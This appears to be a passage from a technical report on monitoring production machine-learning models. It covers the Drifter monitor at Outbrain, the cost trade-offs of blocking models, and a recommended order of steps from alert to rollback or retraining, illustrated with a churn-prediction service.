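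If a broken model would cost $10,000 and an unnecessary delay $500, the team should block a model whenever p, the probability that it is broken, is above about 5%. A monitor with a precision of 13% would be good enough for blocking, but too many of its alerts would be false to justify waking an engineer at night. A single delay did little harm to Yandex's ad model, which lost about 0.02 points for each day of age. It would probably do more harm at ByteDance, where the model constantly has to learn about new videos.

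This calculation treats each decision separately, but unnecessary blocks can accumulate. Suppose a rival launches a cheaper music service and customers' habits change permanently. The data look unusual day after day, and the gate blocks models that could have learned about the change. GATE's short memory limits the blocking to about a week, but it also lets a lasting fault through. An engineer therefore has to find out within that week whether the cause is a real change in behavior or a fault.

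Blocking also doesn't help the model that is already in service. If payments suddenly arrive in cents, the old model reads them too.

### Drifter at Outbrain

*Drifter* (Škrlj, Ki-Tov and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor for the recommendation and advertising models of the company Outbrain, whose system makes up to a billion predictions per second. Each team runs its own copy of the monitor, which reads the team's data in small batches and tracks three main things about each feature: *coverage*, the share of rows that have a value; *cardinality*, the number of distinct values; and a score for how closely the feature is related to the outcome, such as a click. For example, if a team has set a limit of 20 percentage points, Drifter raises an alert when coverage drops from 95% to 60% within an hour.

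The score helps separate important features from unimportant ones. If a feature loses half its values but was hardly related to clicks, the loss probably doesn't matter much. But the score doesn't estimate harm, because a feature can be closely related to clicks but add little to what the model learns from other features.

The best evidence for Drifter concerns its use of computing resources. In a week of measurements on live traffic, one copy used less than one processor on average and stayed within a gigabyte of memory even during peaks. The paper gives the load as millions of records per minute in one place and per ten minutes in another. To reduce computation, Drifter estimates the number of distinct values instead of counting them, and limits the number of feature combinations it examines in each batch.

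The evidence that Drifter finds real problems is a single case. One of a model's more important features went missing for a while. Its coverage and score both dropped, and the effect on the model became visible slightly later. After the values returned, the score recovered but varied more than before, which suggests that the process that produced the feature had also changed. Škrlj and colleagues don't report precision, a count of false alarms or an estimate of missed faults. Teams must also choose their own thresholds with Drifter, a problem the interviewed engineers complained about.

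Drifter could read raw data directly, so the team at first saw no need to prepare the data exactly as the models' pipelines do. They later decided that Drifter had to follow those steps closely, because people mostly used it to explain what had gone wrong with a model's inputs. A monitor that reads only the raw table can't detect a fault that arises between the table and the model.

### A recommended order of work

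No company has published a test of a complete process from the first warning to the repair. The steps below combine recommendations from the November 2026 review with practices from earlier studies, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Measured support | What rests on advice or single cases |
|---|---|---|
| Set an age limit for each feature | Measurements of the harm from old features | Where to set the limit |
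| Check data at every handover | Tests with planted faults | How many checks to run |
| Attach lineage to alerts | None on time saved in live use | Nearly all of it |
| Rank alerts by estimated harm | Experiments on past data | Use in a live service |
| Hold out some traffic | Statistical theory of sampling | How much traffic to hold out |
| Roll back or use a fallback before retraining | None that compares the responses | The order, apart from incident reports |

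The easiest way to catch a stopped job is to set an age limit for each feature. In the churn service, a healthy play count is at most 27 hours old, so a limit of 30 hours would have triggered an alert by 26 May, almost a week before the wrong score on 1 June. A customer's country could safely be a month old. The limits should also depend on how much harm an old value does, since Ralf's refresh scheduling improved predictions even when the features were older on average.

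Checks at the points where data passes between teams catch many of the faults that leave values fresh but wrong. The team that runs the play records and the team that runs the model could agree on a list of fields, a minimum number of rows and the share of customers that each join should match. The checks in the *JENGA* experiments missed about a third of the harmful faults. Naveed and colleagues also recommend testing monitors on past incidents or planted faults before relying on them, and reviewing the thresholds whenever the pipeline changes. This review is easy to forget because the person who changes a pipeline often doesn't know who monitors its output.

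When a check fails, the alert should include the feature's lineage, including when each job last ran and what changed recently. Difficulty tracing a fault to its cause is the most common problem in the review, reported in 31 sources. Naveed and colleagues suggest giving each request an identifier that follows it through the data preparation, the model and the final decision. Software could then combine the records and rank the likely causes of a fault. Nobody has yet measured how much time this would save. Naveed and colleagues also point out that no source covers monitoring of all five layers of a system, from data preparation to business results. One of those layers exists only in systems with AI agents, so the gap is less serious for a churn model.

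The team then has to decide which alerts to act on. *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (2020) proposes alerting engineers only when the model's predicted accuracy or a business measure falls, because alerting on feature changes alone causes many false alarms. This would spare the churn team many harmless alerts, but if concept drift left the features unchanged, the team would not be alerted until renewals fell. It is safer to keep the other checks running and use estimated harm, such as the repair gain, to decide what an engineer looks at first. Naveed and colleagues recommend comparing such estimates with the labels that arrive later, for a sample of cases with and without an alert. The sample needs cases without an alert because only those can show what the monitor missed.

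Holdout traffic, the small share of predictions that the service doesn't act on, provides cleaner labels for that comparison. How much to hold out depends on the size of the service. In the earlier example of a test for harm, confirming a large rise in errors took about 330 labels. If the churn service has 100,000 high scorers a month and withholds offers from 1% of them, it gets 1,000 labels a month. With 10,000 high scorers a month and the same 1%, it would take more than three months to hold out 330 customers, and another 37 days for the last of their labels to arrive. A small service should probably hold out a larger share, or accept that this method will detect only long-lasting problems.

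The last decision is how to limit the damage while engineers look for the cause. The right response depends on what is broken:

- If a new model learned from corrupted data, the team can go back to the previous version.
- If a code change broke a feature, going back to the old model doesn't help, because it reads the same broken feature. The team has to reverse the code change or restore the last correct data.
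- If the team can't restore the feature quickly, it can switch to a simpler model that doesn't use it. The churn service could score customers by age, country and payment history until the listening figures return.

Cloudflare's recovery is the clearest example of the second response, because going back to an older copy of the feature file restored most of its traffic. A fallback also needs its own monitor, or the service may run on the simpler model unnoticed for weeks.

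Retraining should come after these steps because it needs recent labels and can cause the model to learn the fault. It is the response that most needs a diagnosis first, but it is also one of only two that the review's sources describe as automatic. The other is filtering out a chatbot's unacceptable output. Naveed and colleagues recommend introducing any new automatic response in stages. The software should first suggest an action, then carry it out with a person's approval, and act alone only after it has proved reliable.

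If customers have changed, a rollback would make the predictions worse, because the previous model is even more out of date than the current one. The churn team should therefore check the age of its snapshots, the joins and recent code changes before rolling back. If it finds no problems there and the labels show that customers with the same features now behave differently, retraining is the right fix.
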